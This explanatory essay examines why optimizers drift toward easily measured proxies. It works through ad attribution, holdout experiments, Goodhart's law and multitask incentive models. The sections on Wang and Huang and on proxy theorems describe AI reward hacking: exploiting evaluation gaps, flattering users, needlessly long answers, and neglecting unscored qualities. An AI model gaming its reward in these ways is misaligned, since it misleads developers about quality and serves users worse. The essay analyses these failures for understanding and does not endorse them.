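# Why automated optimizers drift toward whatever outcomes are easiest to measure

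## What makes an outcome easy to measure

Many automated systems repeatedly adjust their choices to raise a score. Advertising software does this when it bids for space on web pages, and so does the process that trains a language model. The score is usually something people can count that is only related to what they want from the system. Over many rounds, the system tends to shift toward results that are recorded quickly and easily traced to one action, and away from results that are slow, scattered or hard to trace.

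Suppose a shop's advertising system can show an ad to a regular customer who was about to buy anyway, or to a stranger whom the ad might persuade. It shows one ad to each of 1,000 regulars and 1,000 strangers, at ten cents per ad. Each sale brings the shop $5 in profit before the cost of the ads. Every buyer clicks the ad on the way to the checkout, so the shop's software credits the ad with every sale.

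| | Regular customers | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales if the shop shows no ad | 500 | 10 |
| Sales with the ad, all credited to it | 510 | 40 |
| Sales the ad caused | 10 | 30 |
| Ad cost per credited sale | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| Ad cost per caused sale | $10.00 | $3.33 |

The $100 spent on ads to strangers brought in $150 of extra profit, compared with $50 for the $100 spent on ads to regulars. But the shop's records show a lower cost per sale for regulars, so a system that buys more of whatever has the lowest recorded cost per sale will send regulars more ads.

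The advertising system here is an *optimizer*, which is any system that repeatedly changes its choices to raise a score, such as a bidding algorithm, a training process or an AI agent. The *target* is what the shop wants, which is extra profit. The *proxy* is the measured quantity that determines the optimizer's reward in place of the target, here sales that follow a click. *Drift* is the shift of budget or effort over repeated rounds, here toward the regulars.

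People have a decent reason to use proxies, since the target is often hard to measure. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, people care about health but count steps. A proxy may cover only part of what people value, cover all of it with crude weights, or be some other quantity that has so far correlated with it.

### Credited sales and caused sales

*Attribution* is a rule that assigns credit for an outcome, such as a sale, to earlier actions, such as showing an ad. The shop's software uses *last-click attribution*, which gives all the credit to the last ad the buyer clicked within a fixed number of days. Other rules divide the credit, such as one quoted in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) that gives 40 percent each to the first and last ads a buyer viewed and shares the remaining 20 percent among the ads in between. These rules are accounting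 conventions, and they would assign all the credit for a sale to ads even if no ad had changed the buyer's mind.

*Incrementality* is the number of outcomes an action caused, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. To know it, one needs the *baseline rate*, the chance that the outcome occurs with no action by the optimizer. Lewis and Wong (2022), in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, put the pieces into one line:

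$$y=\alpha+\beta x+\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is a customer's purchases, $x$ the number of ads the customer sees, $\alpha$ the baseline, $\beta$ the purchases that each ad adds, and $\varepsilon$ chance. An ad is worth buying if $\beta$ times the profit per sale exceeds the ad's cost. The baseline doesn't affect this decision, because a thousand extra sales are worth the same whether the baseline is 1,000 or 10,000. But a last-click report combines $\alpha$ and $\beta x$ into a single total. The share of sales that the ads caused, $\beta x/(\alpha+\beta x)$, is about 2 percent for the shop's regulars and 75 percent for the strangers, and neither figure can be calculated from the click records alone.

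Nobody can observe the same customer both seeing an ad and not seeing it, so a *holdout experiment* withholds the ad from a randomly chosen group. With large groups, as *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) explains, random assignment removes systematic differences between the people in them, so the ad must have caused any gap in their purchases. A test that compares two ads, with no group that sees neither, can show which ad does better but not whether both lose money. The comparison should count total purchases across all the seller's channels, as *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out, so that a sale the ad merely moves from one channel to another doesn't add to the gap between the groups.

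*Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) describes advertising experiments as costly, delayed and noisy, and holding out half of all shoppers would keep advertisers from reaching much of the audience they want. So advertisers use attribution daily and run experiments occasionally to check it.

### Four properties that make measurement easy

An outcome is easy to measure if somebody records it, it appears soon, it varies little for unrelated reasons, and a record ties it to one action. These properties often occur together, but each can occur alone.

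A car dealer records each purchase to the dollar. But the buyer may have taken months to decide, a shopper spends either tens of thousands of dollars or nothing, and the buyer has seen billboards and television commercials as well as online ads. By contrast, a reader's irritation at a web page crowded with ads arises within seconds, but no log contains it, it varies with the reader's mood, and no single ad on the page caused it.

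Low noise on its own is rarer. A town's habit of buying its shoes at one shop may barely change from year to year, but it took decades to form, appears in no ledger and owes little to any particular advertisement. Credit can also be clear when an outcome is otherwise hard to measure, as when a shop assistant spends an hour fitting somebody's first pair of walking boots and wins a customer for life. The customer could name the assistant, but the shop's till has no record of who helped. The value also arrives over twenty years, and most such fittings don't win a lifelong customer.

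Sales, which most advertisers care about, tend to do badly on all four counts. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers matched a retailer's sales records to about 1.6 million Yahoo users and withheld its ads from a random 19 percent of them. The researchers estimated that 93 percent of the ads' effect fell in physical stores, where an online conversion count misses it, and that 78 percent came from people who never clicked. The effect also lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Purchases are noisy too. Across 25 large experiments at Yahoo, the standard deviation of a customer's spending was typically ten times the mean. In a worked example with typical figures, a profitable campaign adds 35 cents to average spending, while the standard deviation is $75. And when a buyer has seen the same shoes advertised all week, there is no record of which ad mattered, if any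 did.

Ad clicks are frequent and well defined, software logs them immediately, and they can't happen unless the ad is shown. An outcome with all these advantages is a *legible outcome*. A *diffuse outcome* is spread so thinly over many people, places or causes that no single record shows it.

However, a visit that is easy to credit to an ad was not necessarily caused by it. If a famous shop gets 200 clicks from 100,000 ads, some of those visitors would have come anyway, through unpaid search results or by typing in its address. The same ads for an unknown shop may have brought in 200 new visitors.

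### Early statements of the idea

This observation predates the software. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, describes an insurer that judged the accuracy of its claims payments by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers protested only when the firm paid too little, and new staff soon learned the norm: "When in doubt, pay it out!" One cause Kerr lists is that some parts of a job are more visible than others. Publications, for example, are easier to demonstrate than teaching. The multitask model in economics later described this division of effort mathematically. Also in the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that heavy use of a social statistic in decisions encourages people to corrupt it, and that it then distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, an employment office rated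 its staff on placements, and they then concentrated on the easiest cases.

Central banks had chosen as targets the measures of the money supply with the steadiest link to national income. By 1975, many of the links between money supply measures and income had broken, most badly for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. His *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes this as a throwaway line based on only limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

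### Neglect, false credit and Goodhart's law

People now cite Goodhart's law for almost any problem with a metric. Distinguishing it from neglect and false credit is useful because a fix for one may do nothing for another.

*Neglect* means that too little effort goes to a valued outcome because the proxy omits it or gives it too little weight. Imagine a shop that sells on the web and by telephone but scores its advertising system only on web sales, which it measures properly with holdout experiments. The system buys every profitable web ad but never tries the radio ad that would have brought in more callers. The system gets no false credit, and the measure hasn't decayed, since an extra web sale is worth as much to the shop as it ever was.

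Neth examines a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about an optimizer with limited resources and a proxy that tracks only some of the features people value. If the optimizer reaches the proxy's maximum, every feature outside the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because any resources used on it could have raised the score instead. In Neth's example, a world with happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ has a worth of $x+y$, and resources limit it to $2^x+2^y\le 20$. Maximizing happiness alone leads to $x\approx 4.25$ and $y=0$. This lowers the worth of a world that began at $(3,3)$ from 6 to about 4.25, but raises the worth of one that began at $(2,2)$ from 4 to about 4.25.

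Neglecting a feature does not always leave people worse off than before. Neth's condition for harm is that some omitted feature is now above its minimum and matters so much that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it entirely. Many real cases seem to meet this condition, though the theorem covers only the end point, not how soon an optimizer reaches it.

*False credit* is reward for an outcome that would have happened without the optimizer's action. Suppose a bakery's app sends a coupon to every customer already in the queue and counts each coupon as a sale won. The bakery sells only over the counter, so the count leaves out no sales, and the coupons take no effort away from anything else the bakery values. The count is as wrong on the first morning as it is a year later, so optimization pressure did not cause the error. To correct it, the bakery needs to see what happens when some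 customers in the queue get no coupon. Adding more measurements, the natural remedy for neglect, would not help much.

Goodhart's law, in the strict sense, requires optimization pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Say a shop notices that people on its mailing list buy three times as often as other people, and starts to reward its advertising system for sign-ups. The system tries a free prize draw, which brings in thousands of sign-ups. The draw caused all of them, so the system is credited correctly, and it costs so little that the ads that produce sales keep their full budget. But the new subscribers want the prize and buy nothing, so a sign-up no longer predicts a purchase.

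Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four routes to such a collapse:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high score also selects for lucky error. If a score is the true value plus noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, an option that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. No inexact measure escapes this.
- *Extremal*: very high scores occur under conditions unlike the ones in which anyone observed the link.
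- *Causal*: the intervention itself breaks the link, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them. The prize draw did much the same to sign-ups.
- *Adversarial*: other people, with goals of their own, respond to the metric. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, model a version of this in which people pay some cost to manipulate the data that a prediction algorithm will read about them.

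How much damage optimizing a proxy does depends heavily on the proxy's rare, very large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which selecting for a high score keeps finding better options as long as extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection first stops helping and then does harm.

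In practice, these faults make each other worse. In the example of the shop with regulars and strangers, the system credited ads from the first day with sales that would have happened anyway, but this did limited damage while it split the ads evenly. Once it moved money toward the customers with the most credited sales, it was in effect selecting people who were likely to buy without ads. Credited sales then became a worse guide to extra profit, and the strangers got no ads.

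### Why advertising is a useful test case

Advertising has a clear target, the profit that ads cause minus what they cost. Lewis and Wong, of Netflix, describe an automated bidding system that has to process more than 10 billion auctions a day, compute each bid in under about ten milliseconds and update its model several times an hour, so an error in how much credit it gives an ad can soon misdirect spending. Because software decides who sees each ad, it can also withhold ads from people at random. This lets researchers measure the proxy and the target side by side, on millions of people, as often as they can afford to, which few other fields allow.

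Advertising is a better test of false credit than of neglect, because its target is a sum of money, which leaves out whatever nobody prices. The experiments also come mostly from large companies with scientists on staff. Most advertisers rely on tools from advertising technology companies, which Lewis and Wong say "optimize for the 'wrong' metric." Even eBay, which had the means to avoid this mistake, made it. Its researchers found through experiments that giving credit based on clicks had led to a massive misallocation of the company's advertising money.

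## Why effort moves toward what is scored

Economists developed a theory of why some tasks get neglected by studying how firms pay people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why many jobs carry a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist, when theory predicted that employers would tie pay to results. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, so a bonus for one task also changes how much attention the others get.

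One of their examples is a dispute over tying teachers' pay to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the tests. In the model, both predictions can come true at once.

### A teacher with two tasks

Suppose a teacher spends $t_1$ hours a day on basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and $t_2$ hours on creative thinking, which nobody measures. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of $b$ per test point, and each hour of drill adds one point on average. The work costs the teacher $C(t_1,t_2)$, which counts fatigue and subtracts any enjoyment. The teacher adds hours to each task until one more hour would cost as much as it pays:

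$$C_1=b,\qquad C_2=0$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of one more hour on each task. Let $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ be the rates at which those costs rise as the teacher does more of the same task, and $C_{12}$ the amount by which an extra hour on one task raises the cost of an hour on the other. Differentiating both conditions gives the response to a larger bonus:

$$\frac{dt_1}{db}=\frac{C_{22}}{C_{11}C_{22}-C_{12}^2},\qquad \frac{dt_2}{db}=\frac{-C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22}-C_{12}^2}$$

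The model assumes strictly convex costs, which makes the denominator positive, so a larger bonus always increases drill. A larger bonus also reduces creative teaching whenever $C_{12}$ is positive, meaning that the tasks compete for the same time or energy.

For example, let the cost be $\tfrac12t_1^2+\tfrac12t_2^2+\tfrac12t_1t_2-3t_1-3t_2$, where the last two terms stand for enjoyment. With no bonus, the teacher spends two hours on each task. With a bonus of 1.5, drill rises to four hours and creative teaching falls to one. The teacher works five hours instead of four, as the supporters predicted, but the students lose an hour of creative teaching, as the critics warned.

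The school wants the largest value from the teaching after subtracting the teacher's costs. It also has to compensate a cautious teacher for an income that depends on noisy tests. If another hour is worth $v_1$ for drill and $v_2$ for creative thinking, the best bonus is

$$b^*=\frac{v_1-v_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+\rho\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

where $\rho$ measures the teacher's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The numerator is the value of an hour of drill minus the value of the creative teaching it displaces, which in the example is half an hour. So if creative teaching is worth twice as much per hour, the best bonus is zero, even if the test has no noise at all. The bonus of 1.5 would leave the total value at 6, since $2+2\times2=4+2\times1$, and the teacher would work an extra hour for nothing. If creative teaching is worth still more, the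 formula gives a negative bonus. But Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a worker who can lower the measured result at no cost would simply do so, which makes zero the best available choice.

Noise gives an employer a separate reason to favor well-measured tasks. If two measurable, equally valuable tasks don't compete, and $\rho$, $v$ and each task's own cost slope all equal 1, the best bonus for each task is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. That is 0.8 for a task with a noise variance of 0.25 and 0.2 for one with a variance of 4. These bonuses are optimal for the employer, but they give the worker four times as much reason to attend to the less noisy task. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) extends the model to the choice of a manager and finds that a firm can offset this imbalance by appointing someone who cares more than the firm does about the badly measured side of the job.

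### When any bonus does harm

In the extreme case, an hour of work is equally demanding whichever task the worker spends it on. The worker then puts every hour into whatever pays most, so even a tiny bonus for the measured task leads the worker to abandon the other.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely reward finishing on time, though delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. Suppose the job is worthless without courtesy and attention to detail, which no contract can measure. A contractor with a bonus for speed would spend no time on either. Under a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to work up to some limit without extra pay and doesn't mind how that time is divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. The fixed wage is best even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Commercial construction contracts often do reward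 timely completion, and Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial work being more standardized, which lets the buyer specify and check its quality. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would nullify any deadline.

They also cite other patterns that fit the theory. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their stores when the article appeared. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee owns the store's long-run value and so has a reason to look after it, but a manager with a large sales bonus would not. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each salesperson's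 sales. This evidence supports the theory only indirectly, because it concerns the contracts firms choose and not how workers divide their time.

The contractor's fixed wage also depends on people's willingness to do some work without a bonus and to follow instructions about how to divide it, which software may lack. A bidding algorithm with no score to raise has no basis for choosing one bid over another. Its designers can reduce the score's weight only relative to something else, such as a rule or a second objective.

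### Rewards that track value imperfectly

In the teacher's case, the measure omits a task. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied the general case, where pay depends on something other than the employer's objective. He showed that such contracts generally do not produce the best effort, even when the worker is indifferent to risk, and that the size of the loss depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

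The problem arises when a worker can see differences between situations that the employer can't. Suppose, for example, that a support worker takes easy and hard calls in equal numbers. A unit of effort on an easy call adds 2 points to the worker's score and $1 to the firm's profit, while on a hard call it adds 1 point and $2. The firm sees only total points. Effort $a$ on a call costs the worker $a^2/2$, so a worker who earns $b$ per point puts $2b$ units of effort into each easy call and $b$ into each hard one.

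The firm would like an effort of 1 on easy calls and 2 on hard ones, for an average gain of $1.25 per call after the worker's costs. The best it can do is set $b=0.8$, which produces efforts of 1.6 and 0.8 and an average gain of $0.80, or 64 percent of what was possible. No other bonus does better, because changing $b$ scales both efforts by the same factor and the worker still puts twice as much effort into the easy calls.

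Every call counts toward this score, but the score gives them the wrong relative weights, much as credited sales did in the example of the shop with regulars and strangers. Paying more or less per credited sale would not have changed which customers looked like the better buy.

### Wang and Huang's version for AI

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score by exploiting gaps in the evaluation without doing what its designers wanted. The developer takes the role of the employer, and the AI system that of the worker. "Effort" is the system's limited computation, which it divides among several qualities of its output, such as accuracy, clarity and format. Each quality improves with effort, but with diminishing returns.

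The developer values quality $i$ at weight $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards it at weight $r_i$ if it covers that quality at all. Wang and Huang assume that the system acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities, with these *effective weights*:

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

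The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the system's motivation that comes from the score. The rest comes from the developer's objective, to the extent that training has instilled it. Wang and Huang suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing how the system behaves with and without an evaluation. For a bidding algorithm, which has no objective besides its score, $\lambda$ is in effect 1.

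Their Proposition 1 states that if the evaluation omits at least one quality and $\lambda$ is above zero, then no omitted quality gets more effort than under the developer's best allocation, and the total value is lower than it could be. The proof uses the ratio $\tilde w_i/w_i$, which is $1-\lambda$ for every omitted quality and higher for every covered one, because $r_i$ is positive. With a fixed budget, multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the allocation, so only differences among the ratios matter. If an omitted quality, whose ratio is lowest, got more effort than in the best allocation, every other quality would have to get more as well, and the total would exceed the budget.

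For example, suppose two tasks are equally valued and the output of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation gives one task a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, their effective weights are $1$ and $1-\lambda$. The optimizer then divides its effort between them in proportion to the squares of the effective weights, $1$ to $(1-\lambda)^2$.

| Share of motivation from the score ($\lambda$) | Effort on scored and unscored task | Scored output | Unscored output | Total value |
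|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 55 / 45 | +5% | −5% | −0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | +26% | −37% | −5% |
| 0.9 | 99 / 1 | +41% | −86% | −23% |
| 1 | 100 / 0 | +41% | −100% | −29% |

The last three columns give changes from the even split, which is the best split. At $\lambda=0.5$, a developer who looks only at the scored task sees a 26 percent improvement, but the whole system has become 5 percent less useful.

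The losses also start small. Moving the first percentage point of effort away from an even split raises the score by about 1 percent and lowers total value by about 0.005 percent. Moving from 98/2 to 99/1 raises the score by only half a percent and lowers total value by about 3 percent. An optimizer that improves its score in small steps would therefore do almost no harm at first, and someone who checked total value only in the early rounds would have little reason to stop it.

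### The distortion index

Wang and Huang call the ratio $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$ the *distortion index*, and propose that developers calculate it before releasing a system. The qualities with the highest index are the most likely to get too much effort. Developers would estimate $w_i$ by asking experts or users, and $r_i$ by measuring how much the reward changes when quality $i$ changes. They can measure this because they can inspect the mathematical function that produces the reward, whereas employers rarely have anything so exact for a human worker.

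The index works for comparing equally valued qualities with similar returns to effort, but one of its stated uses is wrong. According to the paper's Corollary 1, a scored quality with an index below 1 gets less effort than it should. But if the reward weight in the example drops from 1 to 0.9 and $\lambda$ stays at 0.5, the scored task has an index of 0.95 and still gets 78 percent of the effort, when its best share is 50 percent. This happens because the unscored task, which competes for the same budget, has an index of only 0.5. A developer who compared each index with 1 would conclude that the scored task needed a larger reward, and increasing it would make the imbalance worse.

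Differences in difficulty also complicate the comparison, since Wang and Huang note that formatting is easy to improve and factual accuracy is hard. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on instruction-following prompts. Each prompt had about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts, and all of them counted toward the reward. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts. An optimizer that makes the easiest improvements first would be expected to produce this pattern even if the reward weighted every criterion correctly, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the reward was distorted. The model may also have lacked the knowledge to get the facts right.

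Wang and Huang offer the index as an explanation of known failures, such as flattering users and giving needlessly long answers. They leave controlled experiments to future work, so the index has not yet predicted a previously unseen failure.

### What the argument needs

Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. Their conclusion depends on tasks competing for a limited budget. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes substitutable tasks, where effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, from complementary tasks, where it makes further effort easier. In the teacher's example, changing the sign of $C_{12}$ makes the tasks complementary, so each unit of bonus adds two thirds of an hour of creative teaching instead of removing the same amount. A school should then pay a larger bonus for test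 results than it would if creative teaching didn't exist.

Even when tasks don't compete for the same resources, an unscored task can go undone because nothing rewards it. The shop that never tried radio ads had this problem, though its web ads took no money from radio. But without that competition, raising the reward for the scored task doesn't make the unscored one worse.

Effort on a scored task may also directly improve an unscored one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept that this overlap reduces the distortion, but maintain that some underinvestment persists as long as the overlap is imperfect. In the square-root example, if a fifth of the effort on the scored task also counts toward the unscored one, the loss at $\lambda=0.9$ drops from 23 percent to about 3.5 percent. If half of it counts, the best allocation already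 puts all the effort into the scored task, so there is no loss at any $\lambda$, contrary to their claim. How much neglect to expect from a real system therefore depends on how much its tasks overlap, which the proposition does not specify.

### One score or many

Wang and Huang argue that a developer cannot avoid the problem in Proposition 1 by using a holistic evaluator, a single judge that gives the whole output one overall score. They consider a holistic score the worst case because one number provides only one dimension of feedback, so the system can improve along only one direction and every other direction is uncontrolled.

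But if the overall score equals the true value, which in the example is the sum of the two outputs, a system that maximizes the score divides its effort 50/50 at any $\lambda$, and nothing is lost. The developer's objective in the model is also a single number. Reporting the qualities separately would not avoid the problem, because the system still has to combine them to choose between outputs, as Wang and Huang's effective weights do.

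The result depends on the direction of the score, meaning the relative weights it gives to different qualities. With square-root returns, the system achieves exactly a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the best possible value, where $\theta$ is the angle between the list of true weights and the list of effective weights. The number of qualities doesn't appear in this formula. At $\lambda=0.5$ the angle is about 18 degrees and the system achieves 95 percent of the best possible value. At $\lambda=0.9$ the angle is about 39 degrees and the system achieves 77 percent.

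*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward plays a similar role in systems that learn by trial and error. Training on the proxy improves the true reward until the system reaches the border of what is achievable. If the angle is above a critical threshold, training then turns along the border toward a corner that is best for the proxy and worse for the true reward. Below the threshold, training doesn't turn this way, which explains why optimizing a proxy doesn't always do harm. The square-root example has no such safe range because its border is a smooth curve, on which any error in the weights moves the best point a little.

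A set of measures can also direct effort toward the right goal. *Performance Measure Congruity* examines the balanced scorecard, a management tool that combines measures of everything thought to create value in a business. It proves that a scorecard meeting a formal definition of balance is congruent with the firm's value, so raising the measures doesn't distort the work. Reaching the best outcome still requires the worker to meet a further condition.

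Wang and Huang's reply does include a practical warning that a judge unable to tell true facts from false ones gives accuracy no weight, however broad its instructions are. They separately find that evaluation covers a shrinking share of qualities as a system gets more tools. That result also relies on counting dimensions, so it applies only if the judge fails to notice how the tools interact.

### When neglect becomes total

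In Wang and Huang's model, a system with some commitment to the developer's objective usually puts at least a little effort into unscored qualities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), consider an optimizer with no such commitment, which corresponds to $\lambda=1$. The theorem described earlier covers this case, and in it every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

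The theorem assumes that raising any attribute uses some of a shared capacity, and that raising any attribute included in the proxy always raises the proxy's value. It does not restrict how the optimizer searches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the result is unsurprising and "may not even be suboptimal", since the omitted attributes may matter little compared with what the optimizer gains elsewhere.

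The main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention. The best arrangement gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing revenue and engagement gives each about 7.1 and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1. If the system starts as a simple chronological feed, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

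A second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit, meaning that the optimizer eventually pushes total value below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of value is compact. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to cause such harm.

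Neth argues that compactness is the wrong test for whether maximizing a proxy does harm. It is too weak, because it can hold in a world where omitted attributes can't fall very far and people end up better off than they started. It also excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level, which makes it too strong. In the example of happiness and beauty, total value can be compressed onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better. Compactness then fails, but the optimizer still sacrifices all the beauty, and people still prefer the balanced world it gave up.

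Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one attribute that the proxy omits above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches a best state, though it may still improve on the present one. *Actual Balance* is the stronger condition described earlier, under which maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. An academic department that rewards only the number of papers would meet this condition if no increase in publications could make up for every paper becoming trivial.

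The two conditions correspond to different losses. The *ideal proxy loss* is the difference in value between the best state and the proxy's maximum. In the happiness and beauty example, those values are about 6.64 and 4.25, so the loss is about 2.4. That is the most anybody should give up to find and maximize the true objective instead of the proxy. The *actual proxy loss* compares the proxy's maximum with the present state, so it can be negative, as it is for the world that began at $(2,2)$. A shop that compares this year's profit with last year's is looking at the actual loss, and it could see steady improvement while earning far less than it could have.

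### When everything is measured but the weights are wrong

These theorems no longer apply once the proxy includes every omitted attribute, but the proxy must still weigh the attributes against each other. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include everything people value and rise whenever any part of it rises, but trade one attribute against another at the wrong rate.

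The same error in a proxy's weights can do much more harm in one setting than in another. Suppose people value $2a+b$ and the proxy is $a+2b$. If the attainable combinations of $a$ and $b$ lie within a quarter circle, as they do when each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, maximizing the proxy achieves 80 percent of the best value. If they lie below a straight line where each extra unit of $a$ means one less unit of $b$, the optimizer produces only $b$ and achieves half the best value.

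Cross and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the attainable states are bounded. If no attribute of a state can rise without another falling, some proxy that increases in every attribute has its maximum at that state. This is true even of the one such state that people like least. In their example, a restaurant gives an AI agent an ingredient budget and accurate data on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or buy cheaper ones and serve more. A proxy that always rewards higher satisfaction can still be at its maximum when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

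The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing which proxies a given training process tends to produce, which Cross and colleagues leave open. Including every attribute also rules out pure waste, because the agent always ends at a point where more of one attribute means less of another. Where the trade-off curve is smooth, as in the restaurant example, an agent that learned roughly the right exchange rate between meals and satisfaction would end up close to the mix the owner wanted.

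## Credited and caused outcomes in advertising

The restaurant's agent had accurate data, and its only mistake was in how it traded meals against satisfaction. Advertising software often works from an inaccurate count of the outcomes that ads caused, and holdout experiments measure the error. In several of these experiments, ads were credited with about three or more times as many outcomes as they caused, but in a few settings the count was too low.

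### Why people who see ads buy more

The obvious way to judge an ad is to compare people who saw it with people who didn't. Lewis and colleagues quote the president of comScore, a company that sells data about web audiences, who in 2008 called this comparison "straightforward" and reported improvements of as much as 300 percent. But the comparison mixes two quantities:

$$\bar y_E-\bar y_U=\beta_E+(\alpha_E-\alpha_U)$$

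Here $\bar y_E$ and $\bar y_U$ are the average purchases of people who saw the ad and people who didn't, $\beta_E$ is what the ad added per person who saw it, and $\alpha_E$ and $\alpha_U$ are the two groups' baselines. The comparison gives the ad's effect only if the baselines are equal.

Suppose 2 percent of the people who see an ad would have bought the product anyway, and the ad persuades another 0.1 percent to buy it. The ad's *lift*, the increase it causes as a percentage of the baseline, is 5 percent. But if 1 percent of the people who don't see the ad buy the product, comparing them with the 2.1 percent of viewers who buy it gives a lift of 110 percent.

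Baselines differ partly because of *selection*. Advertisers pay to reach people who have searched for a product or left it in an online shopping cart, and those people are more likely than most to buy it. Baselines also differ because of *activity bias*, a term Lewis and colleagues coined, which arises even when nobody targets the ads. People have to be online to see an ad, and on days when they browse more, they also search, click, sign up and buy more.

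A one-day campaign for a national brand on Yahoo shows how strong activity bias can be. People who saw the ad made about twice as many searches related to the brand that day as they normally did. But searches rose almost as much in a randomly chosen group who saw an unrelated ad, and comparing the two groups gave an estimated ad effect of 5.1 percent. In another test, the researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to watch a video promoting Yahoo. They visited Yahoo much more that day, but so did people who watched a political ad.

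These biases can also make a useful ad look harmful. In the experiment with a retailer's 1.6 million customers, the researchers tried ignoring their control group and comparing customers who happened to see the ads with customers who didn't. The resulting estimate was three times as large as the real effect and in the opposite direction, because customers who browsed Yahoo heavily tended to buy less from the retailer, with or without ads.

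### eBay's search ads

In 2012 eBay was bidding on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations to place paid links alongside the unpaid results on Google and other search engines. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports what happened when the company stopped.

In March 2012 eBay stopped its ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing for searches that included its own name, such as "ebay shoes." Clicks from Bing to eBay fell by 5.6 percent, but most of the drop was seasonal. Adjusted for the time of year using traffic from Google, where the ads continued, the loss was about 0.5 percent. People who had been clicking the paid link now clicked the free one below it.

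This is the source of the well-known figure that unpaid search recovered 99.5 percent of the lost clicks. Blake and colleagues put it that way, but they note in a footnote that the missing 0.5 percent is a share of all clicks. That is about 1.5 percent of paid clicks, so the recovery was about 98.5 percent. The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error allows for a loss of up to 4 percent of all clicks, or about 12 percent of paid clicks. Two later tests were consistent with this result. When eBay stopped the ads on Google, traffic from Google fell by 3 percent, but the test had no comparison group to account for seasonal changes. In Germany, eBay stopped the ads in a random half of the 16 states, and sales did not measurably change.

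Someone who types "used gibson les paul" may not know that eBay sells guitars, so an ad on that search is more likely to win a sale. eBay stopped all such ads for 60 days in about 30 percent of the United States. It drew candidate regions at random, then used an algorithm to choose test regions whose past sales had risen and fallen with those of the comparison regions, so the final split was not purely random. In the test regions, sales credited to the ads, meaning purchases within 24 hours of a click, fell by more than 72 percent. But total sales were only 0.66 percent higher where the ads continued, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

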